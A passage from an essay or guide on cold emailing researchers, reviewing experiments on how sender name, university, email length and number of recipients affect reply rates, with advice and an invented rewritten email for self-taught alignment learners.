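### Requests for data

Ibrahim and colleagues sent the 16,000 requests for data in January and early February 2026. This time the sender was James Whitfield from England or Kabelo Molefe from South Africa, and he attended one of four universities. Exeter and Cape Town ranked between 150th and 155th in the world, while Wolverhampton and the Free State ranked between 1,001st and 1,200th. Each country had one higher-ranked and one lower-ranked university, so the researchers could measure the effects of rank and country separately. The stated purpose was again an article or a course project.

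Every trait except the email's purpose made a difference. Authors answered 14.7% of Whitfield's emails and 12.1% of Molefe's. They answered 14.4% of emails that named an English university and 12.5% of those that named a South African one. The reply rates were 14.46% for higher-ranked universities and 12.37% for lower-ranked ones. For the two purposes, they were 13.5% and 13.3%. The paper describes these rates as shares of all emails sent, but they match shares of the 13,503 emails delivered. As shares of emails sent, they would be about a sixth lower.

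The supplement also breaks the replies down by version but leaves out about a tenth of them, so the rates below are slightly low. Each rate is based on about 1,600 delivered emails and has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points.

| University | Whitfield | Molefe |
|---|---|---|
| Exeter (England, higher rank) | 16.4% | 13.2% |
| Wolverhampton (England, lower rank) | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| Cape Town (South Africa, higher rank) | 12.9% | 12.1% |
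| Free State (South Africa, lower rank) | 12.0% | 9.7% |

Molefe seems to have lost about 3 points for having a low-ranked institution, and Whitfield only 1. If that pattern is real, a low-ranked institution most hurts people whose names already put them at a disadvantage. But the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many comparisons, so it may be noise.

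An earlier version of the paper described a different data experiment, with 11,840 emails sent in August and September 2024. Malik got replies to 9.6% of his emails when he claimed to be joining New York University and 7.6% when he named Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan. That supports the idea that affiliation matters for data requests, although the two universities differ in both rank and country. Wagner, Adeyemi and Malik did about equally well when all three named New York University, so the effect of the sender's name on data requests is less consistent than the later results suggest.

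Researchers' own accounts also suggest a gap between countries. Of those who had asked for data, 34% in richer regions said they got it more than half the time, compared with 15% in the Global South (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Only 376 of the 66,000 people invited by personalised email completed the survey, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general.

### What 15.7% lower odds means

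Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that sending a data request from a lower-ranked university reduced the odds of a reply by 15.7%, after adjusting for the recipient's field, seniority and similar factors. This reduction is relative; a drop of 15.7 percentage points would have left almost no replies.

Odds are the number of replies divided by the number of non-replies. Out of 10,000 delivered emails from higher-ranked universities, 1,446 would get a reply and 8,554 would not, so the odds are 0.169. For lower-ranked universities, the numbers are 1,237 and 8,763, so the odds are 0.141, which is 16.5% lower. After the adjustments, the difference in odds is 15.7%. The probability of a reply is 2.1 percentage points lower for lower-ranked universities, a relative difference of 14.5%.

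A percentage change in the odds of a reply is close to the percentage change in its probability only when replies are rare. Halving the odds turns a 10% chance into about 5%, but a 67% chance into 50%.

A student at one of the lower-ranked universities who sent 50 such emails would get about one fewer reply as a result. That disadvantage is small compared with how much reply rates vary for other reasons.

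### Other experiments that varied the university

*(Un)Available upon Request* (Krawczyk and Reuben, 2012) reported on 200 emails to economists who had offered to send readers supplementary material. The sender worked at either Columbia University or the University of Warsaw, and half the emails mentioned that he was an assistant professor. 64% of the economists replied, and neither the university nor mentioning his position made much difference. But with about 100 emails per university, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points in reply rates.

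For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023), Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen asked 1,634 authors for data in 2022, in the name of students about to start a PhD, and 54% replied. They compared Carnegie Mellon with Baylor in the United States, and Zhejiang with Chongqing in China. University status had no detectable effect on replies. Authors were slightly more willing to share data with the Baylor student than with the Carnegie Mellon student, which could be chance, or they may have seen a student at a top university as a likelier competitor. Among authors who opened the email, students with Chinese names were 7 percentage points less likely to get a reply, and this seemed to affect mainly men.

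Two experiments found much larger effects. *Global inequality in the academic system* (Gerhards, Hans and Drewski, 2018) tested requests to German sociology professors to supervise a visiting doctoral student, which is close to asking for mentorship. According to Times Higher Education's *Fake applications ‘reveal anti-Asian discrimination in academia’*, 51% of applicants from Yale received a positive response, compared with 43.4% from Penn State, 30% from the National University of Singapore and 29% from Vietnam National University in Hanoi. The National University of Singapore is above Penn State in many international rankings, so the professors were not simply following rankings.

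The other is by Jingjing Zeng and Xiaoran Luo, who sent 308 academics in China the same enquiry about their field. Times Higher Education's *Academics far more likely to reply to elite university students* (2025) reports that 40% answered when the student attended one of the country's top two universities, and 28% when the university ranked around 200th. The elite students also got faster, friendlier and more detailed answers, and full professors favoured them more than junior academics did. The article reports a "69.5 per cent higher email response rate", but 40% is about 44% higher than 28%. The odds of a reply are about 74% higher, so the 69.5% is probably an adjusted change in odds.

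| Experiment | Request | Universities compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk and Reuben | Supplementary material | Columbia; Warsaw | Very small difference |
| Gerhards and colleagues | Supervising a research visit | Yale; Penn State; Singapore; Hanoi | 51%; 43%; 30%; 29% positive |
| Acciai and colleagues | Data | Higher status; lower status | No detectable difference |
| Zeng and Luo, reported by Times Higher Education | An academic enquiry | Top two in China; around 200th | 40%; 28% replied |
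| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025 | A paper | New York; Louisiana State; San Diego State | 10.6%; 10.9%; 9.7% of emails sent |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Data | Higher rank; lower rank | 14.5%; 12.4% of emails delivered |

### Do costlier requests make the university matter more?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that because sending a PDF is routine, an author may answer or ignore the request without thinking much about the sender, which leaves room for unconscious bias about names. Sharing data takes more work and carries more risk, since the files may contain sensitive information and the sender may find a mistake or fail to reproduce the result. An author with those worries has a reason to consider whether the sender is trustworthy, and the sender's university is one of the few clues in the email.

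This is plausible, and it would be bad news for the learner with the failed replication, whose question is the kind that might expose an error. But the two experiments are weak evidence for it. In the paper experiment, after the same sort of adjustment, naming San Diego State instead of New York University lowered the odds of a reply by about 6%, with a margin of error from 18% lower to 8% higher. That range includes the 15.7% drop from the data experiment. Only the data experiment's effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects could easily be chance.

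The experiments differed in more than the request. The authors in the data experiment had published in *Nature* and its sister journals and were on average 29 years past their first paper, compared with 12 years in the paper experiment. The paper experiment compared three American universities that many academics will have heard of, and recipients may not have known or cared that one ranked far below the others.

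The other experiments don't settle whether the sender's institution matters more when a request takes more work. Supervision takes a lot of work, and the effect was large for that request, which fits. But Zeng and Luo also found a large effect for an enquiry, and Acciai and colleagues found none for a data request, even though answering an enquiry usually takes less work than preparing a dataset.

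Familiarity may explain some of this better than cost. Gerhards and colleagues give three reasons why a professor might favour a well-known university. She may want to associate with elite institutions. She may use the university to estimate the student's ability, which she can't observe directly. Or she may prefer places she has heard of. They couldn't tell which reason applied, but a preference for familiar places would help explain why Singapore did no better than Hanoi despite its much stronger reputation in the rankings.

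### Which recipients answered, and what they sent

The researchers randomised the senders' names and universities but not the recipients' careers, so the patterns among recipients are only correlations. For data requests, each extra point of h-index was associated with 0.3% lower odds of a reply, and each extra year since the author's first paper with 1.4% higher odds. An author with 20 more years of experience than a colleague and an h-index 50 points higher would therefore have slightly better odds of replying. For paper requests, years of experience had no detectable association with replies.

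In both experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the share of replies that granted the request was about the same for every name and university. The disadvantaged senders had fewer requests granted because more people ignored them, as in the experiment with fictional doctoral applicants. Outright refusals were also rare in the experiment in *Sharing of science is most likely among male scientists*, where nobody explicitly refused to send a paper and only ten people refused to send data.

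Of the 884 authors who replied to Acciai and colleagues, only 226 shared any data or offered to. That is 14% of the delivered requests, close to the 13% who helped in the 2026 data experiment, even though the overall reply rate was four times as high. Acciai and colleagues sent a reminder after a week and Ibrahim and colleagues apparently did not, so the reminder may have drawn refusals and questions from many people who would otherwise not have replied. The two teams may also have classified replies differently.

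In the 2026 experiment, authors set a condition in only about 2% of replies, for example by asking for more detail, credentials or a request from the student's supervisor. Authors who doubted the student's credentials mostly didn't write back to check them.

### A sender with no university

Every sender in these experiments was affiliated with a university, even if it was a weak one. The experiments didn't test emails from, say, a programmer who studies alignment in the evenings, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about how recipients would respond to her.

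She may well do worse than the student from Wolverhampton, because she has no institution to vouch for her or receive a complaint if she misuses the data. The few authors who asked for a supervisor or credentials wanted something she doesn't have. "PhD student" is also a familiar role that many academics feel some duty towards, while "independent researcher" can describe anyone from a skilled engineer to a crank.

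The measured effect of rank is small. Moving down almost a thousand places led to a drop of about 2 points in one experiment and no detectable change in another, so recipients may not weigh affiliation heavily. The students also wrote from Gmail accounts, so their claimed affiliations were unverified. If recipients discounted the claims for that reason, a learner who names no university loses less. Acciai and colleagues thought that using Gmail had not reduced their replies much, since earlier researchers who wrote from institutional accounts got replies to between 14% and 51% of their requests. That compares separate studies with different recipients, and no experiment here randomised the email address.

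Krawczyk and Reuben's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of leaving out a credential. Omitting the sender's position had very little effect, but the emails still named a university, and the sample was small.

The emails in these experiments also contained almost no information about the sender's abilities. A recipient who can look at a learner's finished work may care less about where she studied. Some alignment researchers took unusual routes into the field, so as a group they might care less than most academics do. This is a guess, since no one has measured their attitudes.

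Lacking an affiliation probably reduces a learner's replies by between a tenth and two fifths, compared with a student who sends the same email. If the student got 15 replies per 100 emails, the learner would get 9 to 13. The low estimate comes from the effect of rank on data requests, and the high estimate is slightly larger than the gap that Zeng and Luo found. An experiment could narrow this range by sending the same question to machine learning authors, with the sender described as a PhD student in half the emails and as a programmer with no affiliation in the other half. Reliably detecting a fall from 13% to 10% would take about 1,800 emails per group, which is feasible across machine learning as a whole.

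## What makes a request easy to answer?

The easiest cold email to answer asks one question that the recipient can answer in about a minute. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he looks at cold emails briefly, and that there is a decent chance he will reply if he can do so within a minute. He has "a pretty high bar" for anything that takes more effort, because he gets more email than he has time to answer.

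Nanda tells senders to assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any point. A quick question should come first, because in the fourth paragraph it may go unread even if it would take ten seconds to answer. He likes bullet points and bold type for the same reason. Senders with a lot to explain can put the detail in a separate document and send one paragraph with a link. He won't read a 3,000-word email, but he may click through to a document if the paragraph interests him.

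A request that takes longer than a minute needs more evidence about the sender, since the recipient has to decide whether to spend half an hour on a stranger. Nanda wants senders to state their most impressive achievements openly. He concedes that this is a very noisy way to choose, but he has to choose quickly.

Good writing can't make every request succeed. Nanda mentors people mainly through MATS, and he tells everyone who emails him for mentorship to apply there. The recipient also needs some reason to reply, even when a request takes only a minute to answer, as the low reply rate for PDF requests showed.

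### Three sets of instructions

*Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* (Nanda and Jemima, 2025) gives the fullest template. EAG (Effective Altruism Global) is a series of conferences for people who want to do as much good as they can, including many who work on AI safety. Attendees message each other through an app to arrange meetings. Nanda and Jemima think a busy recipient is trying to estimate how much good a conversation with the sender would do, so the message should help with that estimate and leave out everything else.

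Schaeffer's (2023) *Advice on Sending Cold Emails* sets a stricter limit of three sentences plus a greeting and a signature. Severin Seehrich wrote the eight rules in *Guidelines for cold messaging people* after receiving a stranger's email with 5 to 10 hard questions about effective altruism, emotional health and moral philosophy.

| | Nanda and Jemima | Schaeffer | Seehrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Conference messages to busy people | Emails to busy people | Any cold message |
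| Length | Five parts; one sample has about 140 words | Three sentences | As short and clear as possible |
| About the sender | One or two sentences, then one to three pieces of evidence of potential | One sentence, relevant to the recipient | One sentence |
| Why this recipient | Up to two sentences, or nothing if it's obvious | One sentence | Why they can solve the problem, and why they may want to talk |
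| The request | What the sender wants help with, then a concrete question | Something that takes 15 minutes or less | All the questions, with explicit permission to refuse |
| Courtesies | None required | None required | Thanks, a line saying that silence is fine, and how the sender found the address |

Nanda and Jemima's template for conference messages puts the concrete question last, which seems to contradict Nanda's advice to make a quick question prominent. The conference setting probably explains the difference. A conference message usually asks for a meeting, so the recipient first wants to know who is asking. Someone who only has a one-line question about a paper should start with it. Conference attendees also expect messages from strangers, while people who receive cold emails may not. The template is only for messages to busy people, and Nanda and Jemima say senders can be much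 more relaxed with anyone less established.

They include two sample messages. In the first, an undergraduate has replicated a paper on how language models refuse requests and published both the positive and the negative results. He asks which of two techniques would suit a follow-up to one of Nanda's papers. The second sender is a software engineer with little machine learning experience. He once spent about two weeks using a small language model to make his company's request processing 30% faster, and he asks how to get past CV screening without a degree. None of the work he describes is alignment research, which is encouraging for learners.

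Nanda and Jemima are keenest to help when advice could change a specific decision. For example, when Jemima went to her first EAG, she was an undergraduate planning to study in China. She messaged an expert on covid and China, and after they talked she applied to Taiwan instead, while China stayed closed.

Schaeffer mainly argues that people feel more obliged to answer a question about a small but important detail that only they understand. If he emailed someone for help with eigenvalues, a standard topic in introductory linear algebra, he would expect them to send him to Wikipedia. His 15-minute limit leaves time for a quick opinion on a project idea, while Nanda's one-minute limit leaves time for little more than a factual question.

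Vinitsky suggests, half-seriously, that an email's specificity should equal one divided by how established the sender is, so unaffiliated learners would need to be especially specific. Two thirds of professors answered the generic email from the fictional doctoral applicants, so Vinitsky's view that generic emails have almost no chance of a reply is too strong as a general claim. But those professors had doctoral places to fill. An alignment researcher at a company has less reason to answer an email that the sender could have sent to anyone.

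### Where the advisers disagree

Seehrich first told senders to ask permission before listing their questions. Commenters objected that the recipient would have to handle two emails and agree to the work before seeing it. Seehrich now tells senders to put the questions in the first email, with a line saying that it's fine to decline. The new version is better for short questions, since the recipient has to read a question to know whether it will take only a minute to answer.

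A commenter with a physics PhD tells experts that even a minimal answer would help, such as the names of some relevant authors. He also mentioned his PhD when he wrote to someone who studies bird aerodynamics, and got a very short reply full of physics jargon that he could use. Stating a background can therefore help the recipient decide how much to explain, as well as whether to reply. Another commenter recalled a high school student who had to interview a writer. The student drafted the entire interview from her published work, including her answers, and asked her only to correct it. The writer was delighted. A learner can similarly include a best guess for the recipient to confirm or correct.

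How far to boast is mostly a matter of taste. Nanda "enthusiastically" encourages it and suggests making it less awkward by acknowledging that the recipient must get many such emails and offering some key facts to help them prioritise. Nanda and Jemima admit that other recipients may like this less, and that the advice may be painful for readers with imposter syndrome. Seehrich instead wants an introduction to show how senior the sender is and how much the two people already have in common. Plain facts that the recipient can check will serve both purposes. For example, "I reproduced the main result of your paper, and the code is here" is strong evidence, and few people would find it arrogant.

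Advisers also differ on whether the email has to offer the recipient anything. Lynch, a software blogger, gets about ten cold emails a month and answers a handful. He says in *Increase Your Reply Rate on Cold Emails to Me* that he is more likely to answer an email that benefits him. Nanda and Jemima tell senders not to bother with this, because they like being helpful and need no other reward. The learner with the failed replication already has something to offer, since most researchers would want to know if their result doesn't hold up.

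People disagree most sharply about whether to write privately at all. One commenter on *Guidelines for cold messaging people* proposed a rule zero, "Don't," arguing that strangers should post publicly, let people choose whether to respond, and message only those who have invited contact. Others replied that some messages, such as an offer of paid work or a note about a typo, are too personal for a public post. Seehrich said the stranger had probably found the email address on Seehrich's homepage, where it was listed so that people could write, and the commenter agreed that this counts as an invitation.

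By that standard, most questions about papers are fine. Many papers print an author's email address so that readers can ask about the work, though this hardly invites requests for mentorship. If a paper's code is public, a learner could ask in its repository first, where other people can answer and later readers can find the answer.

The objection is stronger when the sender wants money. *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff*, a post about charities seeking donations, warns that cold emailing staff at AI companies ruins a charity's chances. It recommends becoming "legibly excellent" instead, so that people the donors already trust will recommend the charity. A factual question is a much smaller imposition than a request for a donation, but some researchers receive fundraising pitches as well as questions from learners.

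### Signals a learner can produce alone

An unaffiliated learner has no university address or supervisor's introduction to offer, but Nanda doesn't think credentials are the only way to impress. He told 80,000 Hours that he is often more interested to hear that someone has contributed substantially to a useful open-source library, or helped with a paper in some specific way, than that they belong to a lab.

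Replicating a paper's results is probably the best signal a learner can send its author. Replication takes days or weeks, so few careless senders will have done it, and the author already knows what the results should look like. A failed replication can work too, if the write-up shows what the learner has ruled out. Otherwise, the author will reasonably suspect a bug, and the learner may look less competent than if the email had never mentioned the experiment.

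A code contribution helps because somebody else has already checked it. Library maintainers usually review a change before accepting it, and the discussion is often public, so the recipient can see the learner's code and responses to criticism. This works only if the link goes to a specific, substantial change. A link to a profile page leaves the recipient to search for one, and a corrected typo shows very little.

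The third signal is the question itself. The recipient has to read it anyway, so judging it takes almost no extra effort. Nanda notices reasonable questions that he doesn't normally get. He also likes it when someone proposes an extension to a paper and asks whether it's a good idea. If it is, he is willing to teach the person when he has time. AI models have made such questions easier to produce, so they are weaker evidence than they were.

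A question can also reveal that the sender has misunderstood the paper. Vinitsky acknowledges this risk but tells people not to worry much about it. He says that only time and work will improve their understanding, and that how a recipient responds to a gap in it is often a good measure of the recipient's kindness. He also says that people should propose a project only if they plan to do it, since otherwise the email is manipulative.

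Beginners with none of these signals can describe what they have done to learn. Nanda and Jemima count a record of steady self-study as evidence of conscientiousness, and they expect less from beginners than from someone with years of experience. Nobody seems to have measured how many extra replies any of these signals brings.

### A vague request, rewritten

The people, emails and results in this example are invented. Marek is a programmer at a bank who has tried to repeat the insecure-code experiment. His model answers almost every question in code. He writes to Dr Hahn, who worked on the original:

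> Subject: Mentorship
>
> Dear Dr Hahn,
>
> I hope you are well. I am deeply passionate about AI safety and have followed your inspiring work for a long time. I am teaching myself alignment research and have been running some experiments, but I have hit a few problems and would benefit enormously from an expert's guidance. Would you consider mentoring me, or having a call about my research and career? I learn fast and am happy to help with anything.
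>
> Thank you so much for your time.
>
> Marek

Marek's email is short enough, at about 80 words, but Dr Hahn can't answer it in a minute, and Marek could have sent it to any researcher in the field by changing only the name.

Marek starts with the request. He would like a mentor, but this week he needs to find out why his model answers in code. Mentoring him would take Dr Hahn dozens of hours, and she would have to agree before seeing any of his work. So he asks for something smaller: "Could you help me work out why my replication of your paper failed?"

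That is still too much to ask, because Dr Hahn would have to debug a stranger's code, which could take an afternoon. Marek lists possible causes and checks the ones he can. He compares his training text with the authors' published examples, finds a formatting mistake, fixes it and trains the model again. It still answers in code. He searches the paper and its appendix for any mention of the problem and finds none. He is left with the question "Did any of your own runs do this?", which only the original team would know and which Dr Hahn can answer from memory.

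He then adds his best guess, that compressing the model caused the problem. If he is wrong and she knows the real cause, she can correct him in one sentence. He also says that a yes or no would help, so that she doesn't put the email aside until she has time for a proper explanation.

The question goes at the top, in bold. For the subject line, Princeton University's *How to Write An Email To Someone You Don’t Know* (2021) recommends saying who is writing and why.

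Finally, he deletes "passionate", "inspiring" and "I learn fast", because anyone can write those words. He replaces them with one sentence about who he is, two about what he found and tried, and a link to the rest.

> Subject: Question from a programmer replicating your insecure-code paper
>
> Dear Dr Hahn,
>
> **Did any of your own fine-tuning runs end with the model answering almost everything in code?** Mine did, and I suspect it's because I compressed the model to fit on one graphics card. A yes or no would already help.
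>
> I'm a programmer teaching myself alignment research. I used your data and settings, and 46 of 50 answers to your non-coding questions came back as Python. Correcting a mistake in my prompt format didn't change that. My code, settings and all 50 answers are here: (link)
>
> Thank you,
> Marek

The new email is slightly longer than the old one, but Dr Hahn can reply after reading only the first paragraph. She might write, "Yes, twice, and both times the learning rate was too high." She doesn't need to open the link, but she can if she wants to check whether Marek knows what he is doing.

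Marek has given up on mentorship for now. By the earlier rough estimates, a specific question about a paper is at least twice as likely to get a reply as a request for mentorship. If those estimates are about right, most of the improvement comes from asking for less, and the hour or two Marek spent narrowing his question matters more than the better wording. That work would have been worthwhile even if Dr Hahn never replied, because Marek found a bug while doing it.

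### Do shorter emails get more replies?

Most of the advice above rests on recipients' reports of their own habits. Schaeffer's evidence is that his method works for him and that people he has shared it with say the same. Recipients may describe the emails they enjoy instead of the ones they answer, and people who publish advice on cold emails are probably more welcoming than those who delete them. No known trial has varied the content of learners' emails to alignment researchers.

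Researchers have tested length in other settings, though, mostly with invitations to surveys. In the best-known trial, reported in *Write shorter messages*, Rogers and Lasky-Fink (2020) asked 7,002 US school board members to complete a short online survey. Half received a 127-word email, and the other half a 49-word version with five sentences cut from the middle. Of those who got the long email, 2.7% (about 95 people) clicked on the survey link, compared with 4.8% (about 168) of those who got the short one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

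Part of the reason may be that a long email makes people expect the task to take longer. In a separate study that the same researchers describe in Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, 29% of people who saw the short email thought the survey would take less than five minutes, compared with 15% of those who saw the long one. The survey was the same for both groups and took about five minutes.

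This is good evidence against padding, but it doesn't show that learners should cut everything. The deleted sentences were mostly about how important and busy the recipients were, much like the first half of Marek's original email. They contained almost nothing about the sender, who was a Harvard professor and had already said so in the first line. But a learner who cuts the link to his code to save ten words is removing information about himself.

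Trials with academics and students have found much smaller differences, if any. In the one closest to a learner's situation, *Short email with attachment versus long email without attachment when contacting authors*, Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2019) requested unpublished data from 88 clinical trials on stroke. They sent some authors an email that fitted on one screen, with the study protocol attached, and others a longer email that explained everything. Mavletova and Maloshonok (2013), in *Effect of Design Elements on Response and Breakoff Rates in Web Surveys*, varied survey invitations at a Russian university, with 2,898 faculty among the recipients. Trespalacios and Perkins (2016), in *Effects of Personalization and Invitation Email Length on Web-Based Survey Response Rates*, tested invitations on students at a US university.

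| Trial | Recipients | Short email | Long email | Short vs long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Lasky-Fink | 7,002 school board members | 49 words | 127 words | 4.8% vs 2.7% clicked |
| Godolphin and colleagues | Authors of 88 stroke trials | One screen, protocol attached | Full description, no attachment | Replies for 80% vs 77% of trials |
| Mavletova and Maloshonok | 2,898 faculty | 116 words | 173 words | 10% vs 9% responded |
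| Trespalacios and Perkins | 1,598 students | Little about the survey | More about the survey | About 47% vs 44% completed |

The last row assumes the groups were the same size, which was approximately true. None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. The stroke study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 30 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about modest effects. The Russian study was large enough to rule out, at least for faculty, anything like the near doubling among school board members. But its shortened invitation was only a third shorter than the original, while Rogers and Lasky-Fink cut theirs by more than 60%.

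A short email may also only postpone a refusal. In the stroke study, 44% of authors who got the short email sent a positive first reply, compared with 20% of those who got the long one. By the end, 31% of the short-email group and 25% of the long-email group had agreed to collaborate, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors who got the long email refused more often, while more of those who got the short one never reached a decision. Among the Russian faculty, 32% of those who started the survey after a short invitation gave up partway, compared with 24% after a long one. The survey had 109 questions, and the longer invitation may have prepared people better for it. If a learner's question will obviously lead to several more, it's probably better to say so at the start.

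Reminders may matter more than the email's length. Godolphin and colleagues had heard from 41% of authors after one email, and from 62% after a reminder four weeks later. They didn't randomise the reminder, so some of the authors who replied after it might have done so anyway. They also offered co-authorship, which Marek can't offer.

The evidence on other features is thin. Rogers and Lasky-Fink report a trial in which 22,694 parents received the same two sentences as either one text message or two. Splitting them raised the response rate by 15%, which supports making messages easy to skim. A subject line asking the Russian faculty to help improve the university didn't get more of them to respond, and 33% of those who started gave up, compared with 23% for a neutral subject line. *The Effect of Invitation Design on Web Survey Response Rates* (Kaplowitz, Lupi and colleagues, 2012) reports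 an experiment with 15,652 people that varied five features of survey invitations, including length and subject line. Several affected response rates, but some may work differently for different groups, which is a reason not to assume that alignment researchers behave like school board members.

Trespalacios and Perkins also tested personalisation, which made no detectable difference. Software inserted each student's first name, year, subject and department into the personalised emails. But in an earlier experiment they cite, with 2,520 students, greeting people by name raised the response rate. Neither experiment tested the kind of specificity that Vinitsky and Schaeffer recommend, where the sender has read the recipient's work and asks something only the recipient can answer. That part of the advice is plausible but has the least experimental support.

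Senders seem to be poor judges of how long an email should be. Rogers and Lasky-Fink asked 148 people which of their two emails would get more survey responses, and 67% chose the longer one. But when they asked 166 professionals whether they would deal with a long or a short email first, 165 chose the short one. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that people judge an email better when they imagine receiving it. So recipients' accounts of which emails they answer, though weak evidence, are probably more reliable than a learner's own sense of what sounds impressive.

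## Whom should a learner write to, and how many people?

A learner should usually write to the first author of a paper or to someone who recently joined a research team, rather than to a famous team lead. Neel Nanda, who leads a team himself, gave this advice to 80,000 Hours, and he encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email someone else. People tend to write to whoever comes to mind first, such as a prominent professor or the head of the team they want to join. Those people get the most email and have the least time, so they are the least likely to reply.

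In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, and the last author has usually supervised it. Marek wants to know whether any of the original runs collapsed into code, and the first author is the better person to ask. She probably started those runs herself, while her supervisor may have seen only the ones that went into the paper.

Nanda thinks junior people can also give most advice and mentorship. Someone who joined his team in the last six months is much more likely to have free time than he is, and still knows plenty that a beginner doesn't. In September 2025 he wrote that one recent recruit would be happy to get more cold emails.

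Nanda benefits if fewer strangers write to him, but the data weakly support his advice, since prominent researchers answered surveys and requests for papers somewhat less often. A long career didn't seem to lower the odds of a reply, so a learner should look for less famous people, regardless of how long they have worked. None of these studies compared the first and last authors of the same papers.

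Junior researchers often change jobs, so the address printed on a paper may no longer work. In *Evaluating the effectiveness, efficiency, cost and value of contacting study authors*, Cooper, Talens Bou and Varley-Campbell (2019) describe emailing 83 authors, some of whose papers were decades old. Twenty-three emails bounced, but the researchers found new addresses for 16 of those authors, typically in under three minutes, and four of the 16 answered straight away.

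Times Higher Education has published the opposite advice, encouraging early-career researchers to contact their academic heroes. It suggests getting help from supervisors and colleagues, which an unaffiliated learner usually can't do. As a compromise, Nanda and Jemima suggest that nervous senders write to some busier and some less busy people and let them decide for themselves. Messages to less busy people need much less preparation, so a learner could write one careful email to a well-known researcher and several simpler ones to others.

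### When only a senior person will do

Some requests need authority that junior researchers don't have. Someone applying for a doctorate, for example, has to find a professor willing to supervise it. According to Penn Career Services' *The art of sending cold emails to future faculty advisors* (2023), applicants often start writing in the summer before they apply, and a professor who hears from them a year too early may have forgotten them by the time they apply.

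A learner who wants a job may also need to write to a team's lead. Richard Ngo's friend got four organisations to create positions for her, and a new team member could not have created one. A lead may also be the only person who can release unpublished code or commit the team to a collaboration. Some senior researchers still write papers alone, so only they can say what they tried and abandoned.

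Even in these cases, a junior colleague may be a good person to ask first. She can say whether the lead is looking for anyone and, if she likes the learner's work, forward it. Leads can also make referrals. Dementia Researcher, a site for scientists in that field, recommends asking recipients who can't help to suggest someone else. A busy lead can do that in one line, and the learner can then begin the next email with "Dr Hahn suggested I write to you."

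### How many emails?

The number of people a learner can sensibly write to depends on the request. Only a few people know what happened in the runs behind a particular paper, but dozens could give a useful opinion on a project idea.

If each email has a 10% chance of a reply and recipients decide independently, the chance that ten emails all go unanswered is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of at least one reply is therefore about 65%.

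That calculation unrealistically assumes that every sender has the same chance of a reply. Suppose instead that half of senders write emails with an 18% chance of a reply, and the other half write emails with a 2% chance. Ten emails still bring one reply on average, but the stronger senders get most of the replies, and the chance that a randomly chosen sender gets at least one falls to 52%.

All the numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much learners' reply rates vary.

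| Emails sent | At least one reply, if everyone has a 10% chance | At least one reply, if half have 18% and half 2% | Chance that a sender with no replies is in the weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 86% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 97% |

The last column can be worked out by imagining 1,000 stronger senders and 1,000 weaker ones. After ten emails each, about 137 of the stronger senders and 817 of the weaker ones would have no replies. So 817 of the 954 senders with no replies, or 86%, would be in the weaker half.

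For those senders, another ten copies of the same email would have only a 28% chance of getting any reply. If they rewrote the email first, and this moved one in four of the weaker senders into the stronger half without hurting the others' chances, the figure would rise to 43%. Unless rewriting barely helps, it's a better use of their time than sending more copies.

The model doesn't show why a sender is in the weaker half, though. Vinitsky's reply rate rose as he became better known, and rewriting an email won't make a learner better known. The sender's name and affiliation may matter too. The learner may also have picked recipients who answer nobody, or the emails may be going to spam, which the learner can check by sending one to a friend. But a learner can change the text and the choice of recipients this week.

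Ten emails is also a lot to send before reconsidering. Five unanswered emails are already decent evidence that something is wrong, and sending three to five at a time leaves more good recipients for an improved version.

### Sending everyone the same text

Copying one email to many people is the easiest way to send more, and some recipients resent it. A stranger's long list of questions led Severin Seehrich to write his rules. The stranger had sent the same email to at least one other person, who complained in the comments that it was rude not to say so. Several busy people might each write much the same answer, wasting most of that effort. The commenter wanted senders to say that they are asking several people, so that recipients can make an informed decision and perhaps agree on who will respond. Someone else pointed out that recipients tend to notice copied emails and become less likely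 to answer, so the sender may not gain by it.

Another commenter asked whether disclosure would cause a bystander effect, in which everyone leaves the reply to someone else. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) tested nearly the same question in *Electronic Helping Behavior*. They emailed 400 graduate students, posing as a fellow student who couldn't find the university library's website and wanted its address. Each recipient could see from the text and the names in the address line that the sender had also written to 0, 1, 14 or 49 other people.

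| Other recipients | Share who replied |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 14 | 14% |
| 49 | 14% |

Adding one other recipient to an email made no detectable difference to replies, though with 100 students per group the experiment could have missed a gap of 10 points or more. Adding 14 cut replies by more than half, and adding 49 did no more harm than adding 14, perhaps because both look like a long list of names.

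Earlier experiments that Blair and colleagues summarise mostly agree. In one, people were more likely to answer a simple question about a university if they were the only recipient than if four others had received it too. But when a graduate student asked people to fill in a survey, the number of other recipients had no effect. People may assume that every survey goes to many others, whatever the email says.

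So the worry about disclosure is well founded, at least for long lists. It's less clear how far the result applies to alignment researchers. Any student could have found the library's address, while a researcher who thinks she is one of three people who can answer a question may feel responsible for replying even if the other two also received it.

The experiment also shows why people send mass emails anyway. If 15 people each have a 14% chance of replying, and they decide independently, the sender has a 90% chance of at least one answer, compared with 38% from writing to one person. But 15 people have to read the email, and about two answer a question that needed one answer.

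Writing to one person at a time mostly avoids the dispute, because the learner has nothing to disclose and the recipient has no one else to leave the reply to. Duke Career Hub (2023) recommends a version of this to students looking for jobs. The student writes to one person at a company, tries someone else after three business days without a reply, emails the first person again after seven, and stops once somebody helps. Three days is rather short for researchers, and a learner who isn't in a hurry could more reasonably wait a week or two.

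If the question is urgent, it is probably fine to write to two people and tell each about the other. As soon as one answers, the learner should tell the other. None of this applies to emails that ask different people different things. A learner who asks five authors a different question about each one's own paper hasn't sent copies of one email, even if each email introduces the learner in the same words.

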